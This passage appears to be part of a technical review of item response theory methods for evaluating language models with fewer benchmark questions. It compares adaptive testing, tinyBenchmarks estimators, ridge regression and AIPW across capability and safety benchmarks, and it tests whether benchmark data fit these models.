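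Truong and colleagues compared adaptive with random question selection using 200 simulated test takers, with abilities drawn from a standard normal distribution. They counted the questions each method needed to reach a reliability of 95%, where reliability is one minus the ratio of the average error variance to the variance of the estimated abilities. In the published version, adaptive selection needed 50% fewer questions on average and up to 82% fewer (53% and 86% in the preprint). An 82% reduction implies that a random question gives less than about 0.045 of information, so most questions in that dataset must be far too easy or far too hard for the simulated test takers. Because the test takers are simulated, the experiment assumes that the Rasch model is correct and measures only how much faster an adaptive test converges if it is.

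On AIR-Bench, the adaptive test reportedly reached 95% reliability after 31 questions, which is hard to reconcile with this set-up. With standard normal abilities, 95% reliability requires a standard error of about 0.23 logits. Under the Rasch model, that takes at least 76 questions, even if each question's difficulty exactly matches the test taker's ability. The lower count probably reflects some scaling of ability or information that the paper does not describe. The percentage reductions in question count may be less affected, because both methods ran in the same simulation.

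### Fluid Benchmarking

Hofmann and colleagues tested adaptive selection on real models' answers. Their method, Fluid Benchmarking, fits a separate 2PL model to each of six benchmarks, using the results of 102 language models from a public leaderboard. It then picks the question with the most information, a²p(1 − p), at the current ability estimate. They applied the method to six other language models, each at 61 to 94 points during its training, and excluded models related to those six from the calibration. Training is a hard case for any fixed set of questions, because a model starts out barely better than chance and may end up solving most of the benchmark.

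To separate the effects of scoring and selection, they compared three methods: the plain average over random items, 2PL ability estimated from random items, and 2PL ability estimated from adaptively chosen items. They measured validity by how far a model's rank on one benchmark was from its rank by accuracy on another benchmark for the same skill, such as commonsense reasoning. They measured noise by adding up the sizes of the score changes between consecutive checkpoints and dividing by the overall change from start to finish. Lower is better on both measures.

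| | 10 items | 50 items | 100 items | 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Distance between ranks** | | | | |
| Random items, average | 20.0 | 15.2 | 16.9 | 9.1 |
| Random items, ability | 14.1 | 11.1 | 10.6 | 8.4 |
| Adaptive items, ability | 10.1 | 8.8 | 8.7 | 8.3 |
| **Noise during training** | | | | |
| Random items, average | 29.0 | 19.1 | 19.8 | 10.2 |
| Random items, ability | 18.2 | 15.7 | 17.8 | 10.9 |
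| Adaptive items, ability | 10.7 | 6.5 | 6.1 | 4.9 |

Scoring by ability accounts for most of the improvement in ranks, and adaptive selection for most of the reduction in noise. By 500 items, the three methods rank models about equally well. Part of the gain from ability scoring comes from correcting for difficulty, and part from 2PL giving more weight to items with high discrimination. The adaptive test also favors these items, so it selects fewer faulty questions. Samples of 100 random MMLU items contained an average of 0.75 items with a wrong answer key or a similar error, compared with 0.01 in samples of 100 adaptively chosen items.

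Ability scoring without adaptive selection did not reliably reduce noise. With 100 random items, ability scores were noisier than the plain average on three of the six benchmarks. On HellaSwag, a commonsense test, they were about three times as noisy (12.0 compared with 3.8). Scores from adaptively selected items had the lowest noise on all six benchmarks.

Hofmann and colleagues also computed the noise figure for accuracy on the full benchmarks and got 23.8, more than twice the value for 500 random items. Sampling more questions cannot make a score noisier. The likely explanation is that the noise figure is divided by the score's overall change during training, so it is inflated whenever the score barely moves. One benchmark can then dominate the average across benchmarks. With 100 random items, the plain average score has a noise figure of 49.7 on MMLU and 3.8 on HellaSwag. Adaptive selection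 does reduce noise, but the averages make the size of the reduction look more certain than it is.

Fifty adaptive items predicted ranks on a different benchmark slightly better than accuracy on the full benchmark did (a distance of 8.8 against 9.1). This is possible because the aim was to predict results on that other benchmark, not to reproduce the full-benchmark score.

The number of items needed also changed during training. Hofmann and colleagues tested one model on HellaSwag and stopped each test once the standard error fell below the average gap between neighbouring models on the leaderboard. This took about 20 items early in training and more than 80 midway through. A test of fixed length would therefore have used more items than necessary early on or been too imprecise midway through.

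### Adaptive tests with graded answers

Many tasks, such as summarization and translation, are scored from 0 to 1 rather than marked right or wrong. Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues extended adaptive testing to such scores in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026). They keep the Rasch curve but treat it as the expected score, p, and assume that actual scores scatter around it with variance k × p(1 − p). The constant k measures how noisy the scores are and is estimated once for each combination of dataset and scoring method. The most informative item is still the one whose expected score is nearest 0.5.

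The program ranks several models at once. It keeps testing until it can separate every pair of adjacent models in the ranking with 95% confidence, giving priority to the cheaper model in each unresolved pair. If the budget runs out first, it reports a tie.

Balkır and colleagues tried adaptive testing on nine combinations of five datasets and various scoring methods. They repeatedly set aside four of 21 models, calibrated the test on the rest, and ranked the four using about 22 items per model, or 2% of the full evaluation. Kendall's τ with the full ranking (the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order) averaged 0.75 for the adaptive test and 0.62 for the same number of random items. The adaptive test therefore ordered about 87% of pairs correctly, and random items 81%. Each model in the random condition received its own random items, which adds noise, so a shared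 random subset might have narrowed the gap.

They did include one shared subset, the items whose scores had best tracked the calibration models' overall scores. Plain averages over these items reached a τ of 0.71, close to the adaptive result. Plain averages and the adaptive test were each the best method on four of the nine combinations. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) describes several ways to build such a subset. One repeatedly adds the item that most reduces the standard errors of the calibration models' ability estimates. Every new model is then scored on the same items, although some of those items provide little information about some of the models.

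The adaptive test had a clearer advantage over the fixed subset on unfamiliar models. Balkır and colleagues calibrated on models from OpenAI, Meta and Google, then ranked one model each from Mistral, Alibaba's Qwen family and Amazon. The average τ was 0.76 for the adaptive test, 0.63 for the fixed subset and 0.58 for random items. The fixed subset ranked the models perfectly on five combinations and in mostly reversed order on two, and an evaluator could not have told from its scores that those two rankings were wrong. This comparison involves only three new models, so a single swapped pair changes τ by two thirds.

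The adaptive program used about 20 items per model. When it ranked one model above another, the ranking was right 99% of the time. But it reported ties for 51% of pairs, while the full data left 26% unresolved.

The 2% figure also excludes the work of calibration. Balkır and colleagues ran 17 models at four temperature settings on every item, equivalent to 68 full evaluations, so the method saves work overall only after about 70 further evaluations. A popular leaderboard or a team testing many checkpoints would pass that number quickly. A company choosing once among five models would do better to run the whole benchmark, unless someone else has already calibrated it.

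Calibrations also go out of date as models improve. Hofmann and colleagues point out that the items no calibration model solved all receive practically the same maximum difficulty. An adaptive test moves a stronger new model to those items within a few steps, where the difficulty estimates no longer distinguish hard questions from nearly impossible ones. The evaluator has to add answers from newer models to the calibration data before the test can rank the strongest models.

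## Studies that predict a full score from a few questions

Many evaluators want to know what a new model would score on a whole benchmark, rather than where it falls on an ability scale, and they don't want to pay to run every question. Researchers can test methods for predicting that score because public leaderboards hold many models' results on every question. They divide those models into source models, whose complete results a method may use, and target models, whose results they hide except for a few questions. The method predicts each target's full score, and the researchers compare the prediction with the real score. They usually report the mean absolute error, which is the average size of the difference in percentage points.

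Any such method has to beat the plain average over random items. The mean absolute error of that average is about 0.8 times its standard error. For a model that would score 60% on a large benchmark, the mean absolute error is 5.5 points with 50 items and 3.9 with 100.

### tinyBenchmarks and its two estimators

Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, introduced two IRT estimators that later studies use as a standard of comparison. Both start from a 2PL model that gives each language model several abilities instead of one:

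p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α₁θ₁ + α₂θ₂ + …) + β))

The θs are the language model's abilities, the αs set how much the item draws on each ability, and β makes the item easier or harder for every model. With a single ability, this is the ordinary 2PL model with α = a and β = a × b. Maia Polo and colleagues tried 2, 5, 10 and 15 abilities and kept the number that best predicted held-out marks.

The simpler estimator, P-IRT (for "performance IRT"), works as follows:

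1. Fit the αs and β of every item to the source models' marks.
2. Have the target model answer a small set of items.
3. Find the abilities that make its marks most probable, holding the item values fixed.
4. Add up its actual marks on the answered items and the predicted p for every unanswered item, then divide by the total number of items.

In the earlier bank, a model has a 90% chance of answering an easy item correctly and a 30% chance on a hard one. If the benchmark has 250 of each, and the model gets 33 right on a sample of 30 easy and 20 hard items, its plain average is 66%. P-IRT counts those 33 correct answers and predicts 220 × 0.9 + 230 × 0.3 = 267 more on the other 450 items. The total is 300 out of 500, or 60%, which is the model's true expected score.

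P-IRT depends on the predicted chances being right. If the IRT model fits badly, the error does not vanish as the number of answered items grows, unless they come to make up most of the benchmark. The second estimator, GP-IRT (for "generalized"), therefore mixes the P-IRT prediction with an average of the actual marks:

GP-IRT = λ × average of the marks + (1 − λ) × P-IRT

To choose λ, Maia Polo and colleagues assume that the average is unbiased with variance v and that P-IRT has a fixed bias b and no variance. The expected squared error of the mixture is then λ²v + (1 − λ)²b², which is smallest when λ = b² / (v + b²). They estimate b from the source models alone. They fit the IRT model to some of these models, estimate the abilities of the others from half of the items, and measure the error in the predicted scores on the remaining items.

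If b is 3 points in the example, λ is 0.0009 / (0.0048 + 0.0009) = 0.16, and the GP-IRT estimate is 61%. With 200 items, v would be a quarter as large and λ would rise to 0.43, so the estimator gives the marks more weight as they accumulate. But b describes how well IRT works on models like the source models. If IRT works worse on the target model, λ is too small and GP-IRT gives the IRT prediction too much weight.

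Maia Polo and colleagues also chose the items deliberately, by grouping those with similar αs and β into clusters and taking the item nearest the centre of each. They weighted each chosen item by its cluster's share of the benchmark. Grouping items by which source models solved them worked less well on 40 models specialized in fields such as biology, finance or code, because their patterns of success differ from those of general models. This difference only slightly affected the clusters based on IRT.

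On four benchmarks, the best methods came within about 2 points of the full score on average, using 100 items per dataset. On MMLU, which has about 14,000 items, the error stayed below 4 points for all but one very weak model in a random group of target models. A plain average would need roughly 380 random items to reach an average error of 2 points for a model that scores 60%.

The error hardly grew when Maia Polo and colleagues used the newest quarter of the models as targets. This was a mild test of how the method handles more capable models, because the newest models on a leaderboard are not necessarily the strongest, and the MMLU targets all came out within about three weeks of each other. Maia Polo and colleagues warn that a rapid rise in capability could cause errors, and they recommend updating the items and the IRT fit with results from newer models.

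### Close comparisons need more items

An error of 2 points matters little when describing one model, but it can change which of two similar models appears better. During training, developers often compare versions that differ by a point or less.

Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, tested the 100-item sets on this kind of problem. They trained ten models with 7 billion parameters that differed only in the random seed that set their starting weights. The standard deviation of the ten scores, averaged over 21 points in training, measures how much a score varies because of the seed alone. The limit in the table's last row is this standard deviation for the full benchmark, multiplied by the square root of (number of items / 100).

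| | ARC-Challenge (science) | GSM8K (arithmetic) | HellaSwag (common sense) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score, full benchmark | 39.7 | 4.1 | 70.1 |
| Mean score, 100 selected items | 46.2 | 3.2 | 71.8 |
| Mean score, GP-IRT on those items | 42.3 | 4.6 | 68.8 |
| Seed variation, full benchmark | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| Seed variation, 100 selected items | 1.80 | 1.16 | 2.06 |
| Seed variation, GP-IRT on those items | 1.86 | 1.49 | 2.42 |
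| Limit for 100 random items | 2.7 | 1.5 | 2.1 |

GP-IRT brought the mean closer to the full-benchmark score on all three datasets, but it did not reduce the variation between seeds. On HellaSwag, that variation was more than ten times as large as on the full benchmark. Madaan and colleagues also ranked 70 models by their estimated scores. In the worst case, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) with the full benchmark was 0.76, so 12% of pairs of models were ranked in the opposite order. Reversals were more common among the better models.

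Madaan and colleagues speak of the "false promise" of IRT, but they compared 100 selected items with the full benchmark, which for HellaSwag has 10,042 items, and not with 100 random items. The limit in the table is a rough substitute for that comparison. Two models that differ only in their seed get somewhat different items right, and the resulting variance in their scores is inversely proportional to the number of items. If all the seed variation were of this kind, it would be 2.1 points on 100 random HellaSwag items. It was 2.06 points on the selected items, so the small size of the test can account for nearly all of the increase over the full benchmark. COPA, a commonsense benchmark with only 100 items, had a similar seed variation of 2.15 points. A developer still can't detect a one-point improvement with 100 items, but this is due more to the number of items than to IRT.

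Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, measured how far apart two models must be on the full benchmark for a small set of items to rank them correctly at least 80% of the time. With 10 items, no method could do this for models 3.5 points apart on MMLU-Pro. Selecting items did help at that size, and the best method was one that clusters items by the source models' confidence, followed by the tinyBenchmarks selection. Ranking models that were closer together often took as many as 250 items, and at that size random items did about as well as selected ones.

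For models 2 points apart, no set of 10 items gave the right order more than 65% of the time, while 500 random items did so more than 90% of the time. Models of the same size are often this close. For 51% of the pairs of models with 8 billion parameters, a set of 25 MMLU-Pro items could not be relied on to preserve the order. Yauney and colleagues mainly tested the items that tinyBenchmarks selects, scored by their plain average, so their results are weaker evidence about P-IRT and GP-IRT as scoring methods.

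### Eleven methods on nineteen benchmarks

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) made the broadest comparison of scoring methods in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*. They tested 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, from language tests with 277 items to the image-recognition test ImageNet with 50,000. Each benchmark had complete results for at least 83 models. In the main experiments, they gave every target model 50 items and repeated the procedure 100 times.

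The study split the models into source and target models in two ways. The first split randomly assigned three quarters of the models as sources and the rest as targets, so the two groups were alike. The second used the weakest half as sources and the strongest 30% as targets, so every target was better than every source model. The table gives the mean absolute error in points, averaged over the benchmarks.

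| | Similar targets, 50 items | 100 items | 200 items | Stronger targets, 50 items | 100 items | 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, plain average | 4.8 | 3.3 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Random items, ridge regression | 2.9 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 13.6 | 12.1 | 11.1 |
| P-IRT | 3.5 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 5.1 | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| GP-IRT | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Random items, AIPW | 3.3 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 |

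Ridge regression gives each of the 50 items a weight and predicts the full score from the weighted sum of the marks. It chooses the weights that best reproduce the source models' full scores, with a penalty on large weights to avoid fitting noise. It does not estimate ability or difficulty, but with similar targets and 50 items it beat both IRT estimators. Fitting it on ImageNet took 0.02 seconds, compared with about half an hour for GP-IRT. With 200 items, P-IRT was the most accurate of all 11 methods, though by only a tenth of a point. The low errors at 200 items are partly due to benchmark size rather than method, since five of the benchmarks have fewer than 550 items and a target has then answered a large part of each.

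The choice of items mattered little. Zhang and colleagues tried 10,000 random sets of 50 items and kept the one on which ridge regression worked best, but this reduced the error only from 2.9 to 2.7 points. A weighted average over items chosen by clustering had an error of 4.9 points, no better than the plain average over random items. Most of the gain therefore came from learning how scores on a few items relate to the full score.

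Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, predict the full score with a regression on item marks and products of those marks, so solving two particular items together can count for more or less than the sum of solving each. They select items that are informative about the full score but overlap little with one another. With 30 source models and 5% of each benchmark's items, this method predicted scores and rankings better than GP-IRT. Replacing GP-IRT's scoring step with the regression, while keeping its items, also improved the results. The advantage disappeared when there were very few source models.

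### What happens with stronger models

Ridge regression's error rose from 2.9 points to 13.6 when the targets were stronger than the source models. A simplified example shows part of the reason. Suppose that the source models' full scores average 40% with a standard deviation of 10 points, and that luck and the draw of items add a variance of 0.0048 to an average over 50 items. The best linear prediction moves only 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0048) = 68% of the way from 40% to the score on the subset, because much of any departure from 40% is likely due to chance. This adjustment reduces the error for a typical model, but a target whose true score is 80% gets a predicted score of about 67%, 13 points too low.

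In this simplified case, the error would shrink to about 4 points with 200 items. In the actual experiment it was still 11.1 points, so the weights must also have transferred poorly to stronger models. Madaan and colleagues found evidence of this when they measured how well each item separated weaker models from one another and how well it separated the 14 best of their 70 models. Many items that had separated the weaker models didn't separate the best ones, which all solved them. Many others separated the best models well, even though no weaker model could solve them.

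The IRT estimators had much smaller errors, at 5.1 points for P-IRT and 4.7 for GP-IRT. The shape of the IRT curve probably explains this. As a target answers more items correctly, its estimated ability can rise above that of every source model, and its predicted chances of success then approach 100%. Ridge regression makes no such assumption about scores beyond the range of its data. But the IRT estimators no longer beat the plain average, which had an error of 4.6 points. The plain average was also more accurate at 200 items, with an error of 2.0 points, compared with 2.5 for GP-IRT and 3.0 for P-IRT. One would expect this if part of the IRT error is a bias that comes from fitting the item values to weaker models.

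This test is harsher than most real evaluations. Zhang and colleagues excluded the models between the weakest half and the strongest 30%, but an evaluator of a new model can usually calibrate on the best models of the previous generation. Errors in practice probably fall between those in the two halves of the table, and closer to those in the right-hand half when a new model is much better than its predecessors.

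Predictions were worse for unusual models, even when they were not much stronger or weaker than the source models. Zhang and colleagues measured how often a target model and the source models got the same items right or wrong, beyond the overlap expected from their scores alone. For nearly every method except the plain average, errors tended to be larger for targets that were less similar to the source models. An evaluator can't check this similarity in advance, because measuring it reliably would require the target's answers to many of the questions the method is meant to skip.

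### A correction that does not depend on a good fit

Augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW), which Zhang and colleagues adapted from other areas of statistics, was the only method that still beat the plain average on stronger targets. It starts from the plain average and adjusts it for which questions were sampled.

AIPW first learns, from the 50 answered items, how the target's marks relate to the source models' marks on the same items. This yields a prediction for every item in the benchmark, answered or not. If the target has answered n of N items, the estimate is

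average mark on answered items + (1 − n/N) × (average prediction on unanswered items − average prediction on answered items)

In the earlier example, the average mark is 66%. With predictions of 0.9 for easy items and 0.3 for hard ones, the average prediction is 59.3% on the 450 unanswered items and 66% on the 50 answered ones, a difference of −6.7 points. Adding nine tenths of that difference, −6.0 points, to the average mark gives an estimate of 60%. Like P-IRT, the correction removes the effect of drawing too many easy items.

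If every prediction is 10 points too low, both averages fall by 10 points and the AIPW estimate stays at 60%, whereas the P-IRT estimate would fall by nearly 10 points. If the predictions give every item the same value, the AIPW correction is zero and the estimate is the plain average. For random subsets, AIPW is therefore a consistent estimator, meaning it converges on the full score as the number of items grows, however badly the source models predict the target.

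The gain from AIPW depends on how good the predictions are. When the benchmark is much larger than the subset, the variance falls by a proportion of up to the squared correlation between predictions and marks. If the predictions in the example bank capture the two levels of difficulty exactly, the squared correlation is 0.375, the share of variance that lies between items. The standard error then falls from 6.9 points to 5.5, the same reduction that ability scoring achieves with a correct Rasch model.

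With 50 items, AIPW reduced the average error by about 30% for similar targets and 13% for stronger ones. For the stronger targets, it beat the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks with 50 items, but with 200 items it reduced the average error by only 2%.

Another remedy is to ask more questions. Zhang and colleagues write that the plain average beats every other method if it gets twice as many items, but their figures fully support this only for stronger target models. For those models, the plain average had an error of 3.1 points on 100 random items, compared with 4.0 for AIPW on 50. For target models similar to the source models, its error on 100 random items was 3.3, which equals GP-IRT and AIPW on 50 items but is worse than ridge regression at 2.9. Results on a single benchmark can also differ from the average across benchmarks. On ImageNet, AIPW with 50 items was more accurate overall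 than the plain average with 100, though less accurate for the target models that least resembled the source models.

Going from 50 to 100 multiple-choice questions costs very little, so the larger random sample is usually the sensible choice for a single new model. Predicting the full score from fewer questions becomes more worthwhile when each item is an agent task costing several dollars, or when a team evaluates hundreds of similar versions of one model.

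### Why these results leave unequal subsets untested

In each trial of this experiment, a method either gave all the targets the same items or drew items at random from the whole benchmark. No target answered mostly hard items while another answered mostly easy ones, unlike in the example of the two hospitals, so the plain average's only weakness here is noise.

In the example bank, the plain average on a subset with 70% easy items would be 12 points too high, several times the errors of 2 to 5 points that separate most of the methods in the table. The finding that IRT has no advantage for stronger targets therefore applies to random subsets and to items chosen to represent the benchmark. Comparing models on unequal subsets could give quite different results.

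AIPW would also lose its guarantee there, because its correction averages out prediction errors only if the target's items are chosen at random. With a lopsided subset, the full 12-point error would remain if the predictions were useless. Ridge regression could adjust for unequal subsets, because an evaluator with complete source results can refit it to the items a target has answered in a fraction of a second. It would still fail on a target much stronger than the source models. An experiment that gave subsets of different difficulty to targets of different strength would show which of these weaknesses matters most.

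### Safety benchmarks

*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) applied 2PL calibration to six benchmarks where a mark of 1 means that the model responded safely. For each benchmark, it averaged results over 70 to 100 random splits, each holding out ten models as targets. It measured Spearman's rank correlation (ρ) between the models' ranking from a few items and their ranking by full safety score. The table gives the results at the smallest tested number of items for which adaptive testing reached a correlation of 0.90, a choice that slightly favours adaptive testing. Adaptive testing never reached 0.90 on SafetyBench, so that row gives the results at the largest number tried.

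| | Source models | Items in benchmark | Items used | Adaptive items, ability | Fixed subset, ability | Random items, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench | 72 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 67 | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| SimpleSafety | 67 | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| WMDP-Bio | 19 | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| HarmBench | 67 | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
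| SafetyBench | 19 | 11,435 | Over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

Selecting items with IRT clearly helped on three benchmarks, helped slightly on WMDP-Bio and made no real difference on HarmBench. On SafetyBench, it did better than random selection with about 20 items but much worse with thousands. Random selection reached a correlation of 0.90 on SafetyBench with about 556 items.

The poor result on SafetyBench may come from calibration. SafetyBench and WMDP-Bio had only 19 source models each, too few to estimate the discrimination of thousands of items well. A method that looks for items with high discrimination will then pick many whose discrimination was overestimated by chance. This explanation does not fit HarmBench, which had 67 source models. The study suggests that its models differ little from one another, which makes the benchmark easy to shorten.

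Nearly all of the gain came from choosing items. In the reported results, scoring random items by ability instead of by average improved the correlation by at most 0.01, and on Anthropic Red Team with 260 items it lowered the correlation from 0.96 to 0.91. Hofmann and colleagues had found the reverse for capability benchmarks, where ability scoring accounted for most of the improvement in ranks. The findings may differ partly because Hofmann and colleagues compared ranks across two benchmarks, while the safety study compared each subset with the average over the same benchmark, which the average score on a random subset estimates directly.

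The advantage on AIR-Bench also shrank quickly, and with about 50 items, random selection did nearly as well as the other methods. This matters less for a benchmark with cheap automatic marking than for one that needs human judges.

The safety study also argues that ability estimates separate models whose scores are close to the maximum. On Anthropic Red Team, 67 of 77 models scored above 95%, but their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Much of that spread comes from the scale, because converting the plain averages to log odds already gives a gap of 3.8, from 3.1 for a safety score of 95.7% to 6.9 for 99.9%. Near the maximum, a model's position depends on a few unsafe responses. Going from one unsafe response in 1,000 to two lowers the log odds by 0.7, and a difference of one response could easily be luck.

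### Records with few questions in common

Most of these studies start from source models that have answered every question, but public records are seldom that complete. Every Eval Ever, a shared collection of evaluation results, covers 165 models and 36 benchmarks but contains results for only 15% of the possible model-benchmark combinations, and 59% of model pairs have no benchmark in common. In *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses*, Helm, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) simulated these gaps using two sets of complete records. For each task, they kept each model's answers to its own random set of questions, then tried to predict the model's full score on that task.

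The method uses the text of the answers as well as the marks. It converts questions and answers into lists of numbers and treats two models as similar if they give similar answers to similar questions, even if they were asked none of the same questions. It predicts a model's full score by averaging those of the five most similar models, excluding any from the same developer. The table gives the mean absolute errors in points.

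| | 18 HELM tasks, 1 question | 8 questions | 16 Every Eval Ever tasks, 1 question | 8 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 29.2 | 9.2 | 22.4 | 8.1 |
| IRT (Rasch) | 34.8 | 34.3 | 15.7 | 13.9 |
| Similar answers | 13.7 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| Similar answers mixed with plain average | 12.6 | 7.3 | 6.8 | 5.0 |

With one question per task, the plain average is either 0% or 100% on tasks marked right or wrong, so almost any outside information improves on it. With eight questions, the plain average was more accurate than the similarity method on the HELM tasks. The mixture was the most accurate throughout, for the same reason that GP-IRT mixes two estimates.

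This was a weak test of IRT, which performed poorly in it. Helm and colleagues estimated question difficulties only from the largest block of models and questions without gaps. When every model answers its own random questions, such a block may contain very little, and the rest of the data goes unused. Marginal maximum likelihood can use every answer in an incomplete matrix, as long as overlapping questions or models link the data. On the HELM tasks, the IRT error barely fell between one question and eight, which suggests that it came from poor difficulty estimates rather than chance variation in the answers. The comparison was also uneven because the similarity method used the other models' full scores on each task, while the IRT baseline did not.

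Better calibration would not have solved the whole problem. With 93 models each answering eight questions per task, a question in the largest tasks, which have 120 questions, gets about six answers. Even if the models' abilities were known, the standard error of that question's difficulty would be about 0.9 logits. A well-fitted IRT model might still have beaten the plain average by combining each model's results across tasks, but Helm and colleagues did not try one.

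They removed results uniformly at random, so the plain average was noisy but unbiased here too. They point out that in real records, which results are missing depends on the developer, the release date and how well people expect the model to do.

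## Tests of whether benchmark data fit the model

IRT can compare language models that answered unequal subsets of questions only if their abilities are invariant, which requires the statistical model to fit the data. A program will estimate abilities and difficulties from any table of ones and zeros, even a random one, so producing estimates does not show that the model fits. Wright's data on law students passed a direct check of invariance, because ability estimates from easy and hard questions differed by about as much as chance would produce. Researchers who study language models have mostly tested the assumptions behind invariance instead, one at a time.

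In many of these tests, researchers hide some of the answers, fit rival statistical models to the rest, and compare how well each one predicts the hidden answers.

### One ability or several

Suppose that a bank contains mathematics and coding items, all with a difficulty of 0, calibrated on models that are equally good at both. A new model has an ability of 1 in mathematics and −1 in coding, so it solves 73% of the mathematics items and 27% of the coding items. Its overall ability estimate depends on the mix:

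| Share of mathematics items | Expected score | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 73% | 1.00 |
| 80% | 64% | 0.57 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.00 |
| 20% | 36% | −0.57 |
| 0% | 27% | −1.00 |

A rival model with an ability of 0.3 in both subjects gets an estimate of 0.3 from every mix of items, so the new model ranks above it on a test with 80% mathematics items and below it on an even mix. Correcting for difficulty does not change this, because all the items are equally difficult.

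Truong and colleagues tested whether language models have more than one ability by fitting the Rasch model to their 22 datasets twice, once with a single ability per language model and once with a separate ability for each dataset. The average AUC on hidden answers was 0.83 with a single ability and 0.87 with separate ones. They conclude that a single ability explains the answers well. The 0.04 gain is evidence that the separate abilities carry real information, since fitting noise would not improve predictions of hidden answers. But a small gain doesn't show that a model's abilities are similar across datasets, because much of the predictive accuracy in both versions comes from question difficulty.

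An invented dataset shows how little AUC can depend on ability. Half of its questions have a difficulty of −1.75 and half 1.75, and half of the language models have an ability of 0.75 and half −0.75. The stronger models solve 92% of the easy questions and 27% of the hard ones, and the weaker models solve 73% and 8%. Predictions have an AUC of 0.88 if they use both difficulty and ability, and 0.83 if they use difficulty alone. Using a general ability that was unrelated to this dataset would therefore lower the AUC by only 0.05. An AUC of 0.83 is not enough to prove that the general ability Truong and colleagues estimated is better than an unrelated one, though it surely is.

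*Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* examines whether different items favour different models. It covers 1,348 language models on 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of reasoning tasks. Two of the models, versions of Phi and DeepSeek, differ by only 14 correct answers in total, but on 2,158 items exactly one of them is right. Luck alone could produce a similar number, so this is not strong evidence against a single ability. Under the Rasch model, two equally able models disagree on an item with probability 2p(1 − p). In the bank used earlier, where p is 0.9 on half the items and 0.3 on the other half, they would disagree on 30% of items, compared with 37% for Phi and DeepSeek.

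The stronger evidence comes from which items the models get right. One BBH task, Web of Lies, has 122 items with the correct answer "Yes" and 128 with the correct answer "No". BgGPT got every "Yes" item right and every "No" item wrong, and Hebrew-Gemma did the opposite. Their scores on the task are 49% and 51%, so a plain average or a Rasch ability estimate would rate them as nearly equal. A subset with mostly "Yes" items would put BgGPT far ahead. Each model probably tends to give one answer regardless of the question, which few people would call a second reasoning ability, but the pattern still breaks invariance.

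Such habits have a large effect on rankings. When the LSIRM study removed the estimated effect of each model's success with particular correct answers, Phi fell from 396th to 814th, DeepSeek rose from 344th to 97th, and the median model moved 61 places. The adjusted ranking is not necessarily better. In a separate experiment with 17 models, the researchers scored multiple-choice questions both by the probability of the option's letter and by the probability of its full text. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.98, but it fell to 0.88 after a similar adjustment to the letter-based scores.

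The researchers also tested whether differences between models remain after each model is given its own level for every combination of task and correct answer. Differences did remain, but the improvement in prediction was modest. On hidden answers from 100 models, log loss, which is the average of −log(probability given to the actual result), fell from 0.354 to 0.332. This is like raising the typical probability from 70% to 72%.

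HarmBench, a safety benchmark that tests whether models refuse harmful requests, provides a clearer case. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) analysed 81 models' answers to 398 of its items. They counted an answer as safe only if both language models judging it gave it the top mark. They then hid a fifth of the marks and compared statistical models with different numbers of abilities.

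| Statistical model | Fitted values | Log loss on hidden marks |
|---|---|---|
| 2PL, one ability | 877 | 0.470 |
| 3PL, one ability | 1,275 | 0.322 |
| 2PL, two abilities, any item may use both | 1,754 | 0.287 |
| 2PL, ten abilities, any item may use all | 8,770 | 0.284 |
| 2PL, one ability for each of three kinds of request | 1,039 | 0.258 |
| 2PL, one ability for each of seven subjects | 1,363 | 0.255 |

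HarmBench's three kinds of request are direct harmful requests, harmful requests set in a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. A model with a separate ability for each kind predicted the hidden marks better than any single-ability model, and it had fewer fitted values than the 3PL. A single HarmBench score therefore combines at least two tendencies.

The comparison with the one-ability 2PL overstates the case, however, because adding a guessing rate to that model closes about two thirds of the gap. Models do not guess at refusals as they do at multiple-choice questions, so the guessing rate must reflect something else. It may reflect weak models passing the copyright items because they cannot recite the text.

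*Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) argues that the assumption of a single ability may suit language models better than it suits people, because language models all learn mainly by predicting internet text. This is plausible when the models range from very small to very large, since the large ones are better at almost everything. Evaluators usually care most about comparing a handful of leading models with similar overall scores, and there the argument is less plausible, because differences between subjects can easily exceed the difference in general ability.

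One remedy is to estimate a separate ability for each subject or benchmark. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* fits a separate 2PL model to each of eight benchmarks, then uses factor analysis to see which of the eight abilities correlate across 134 models. This works if each benchmark measures one ability. If an item about a harmful request also rewards truthfulness, the benchmark's ability estimate will mix truthfulness with the handling of harmful requests.

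### Equal discrimination

Truong and colleagues found that the 2PL and 3PL models did not predict answers better than the Rasch model, even though real items differ in discrimination. They suggest that there were too few language models to estimate the additional parameters.

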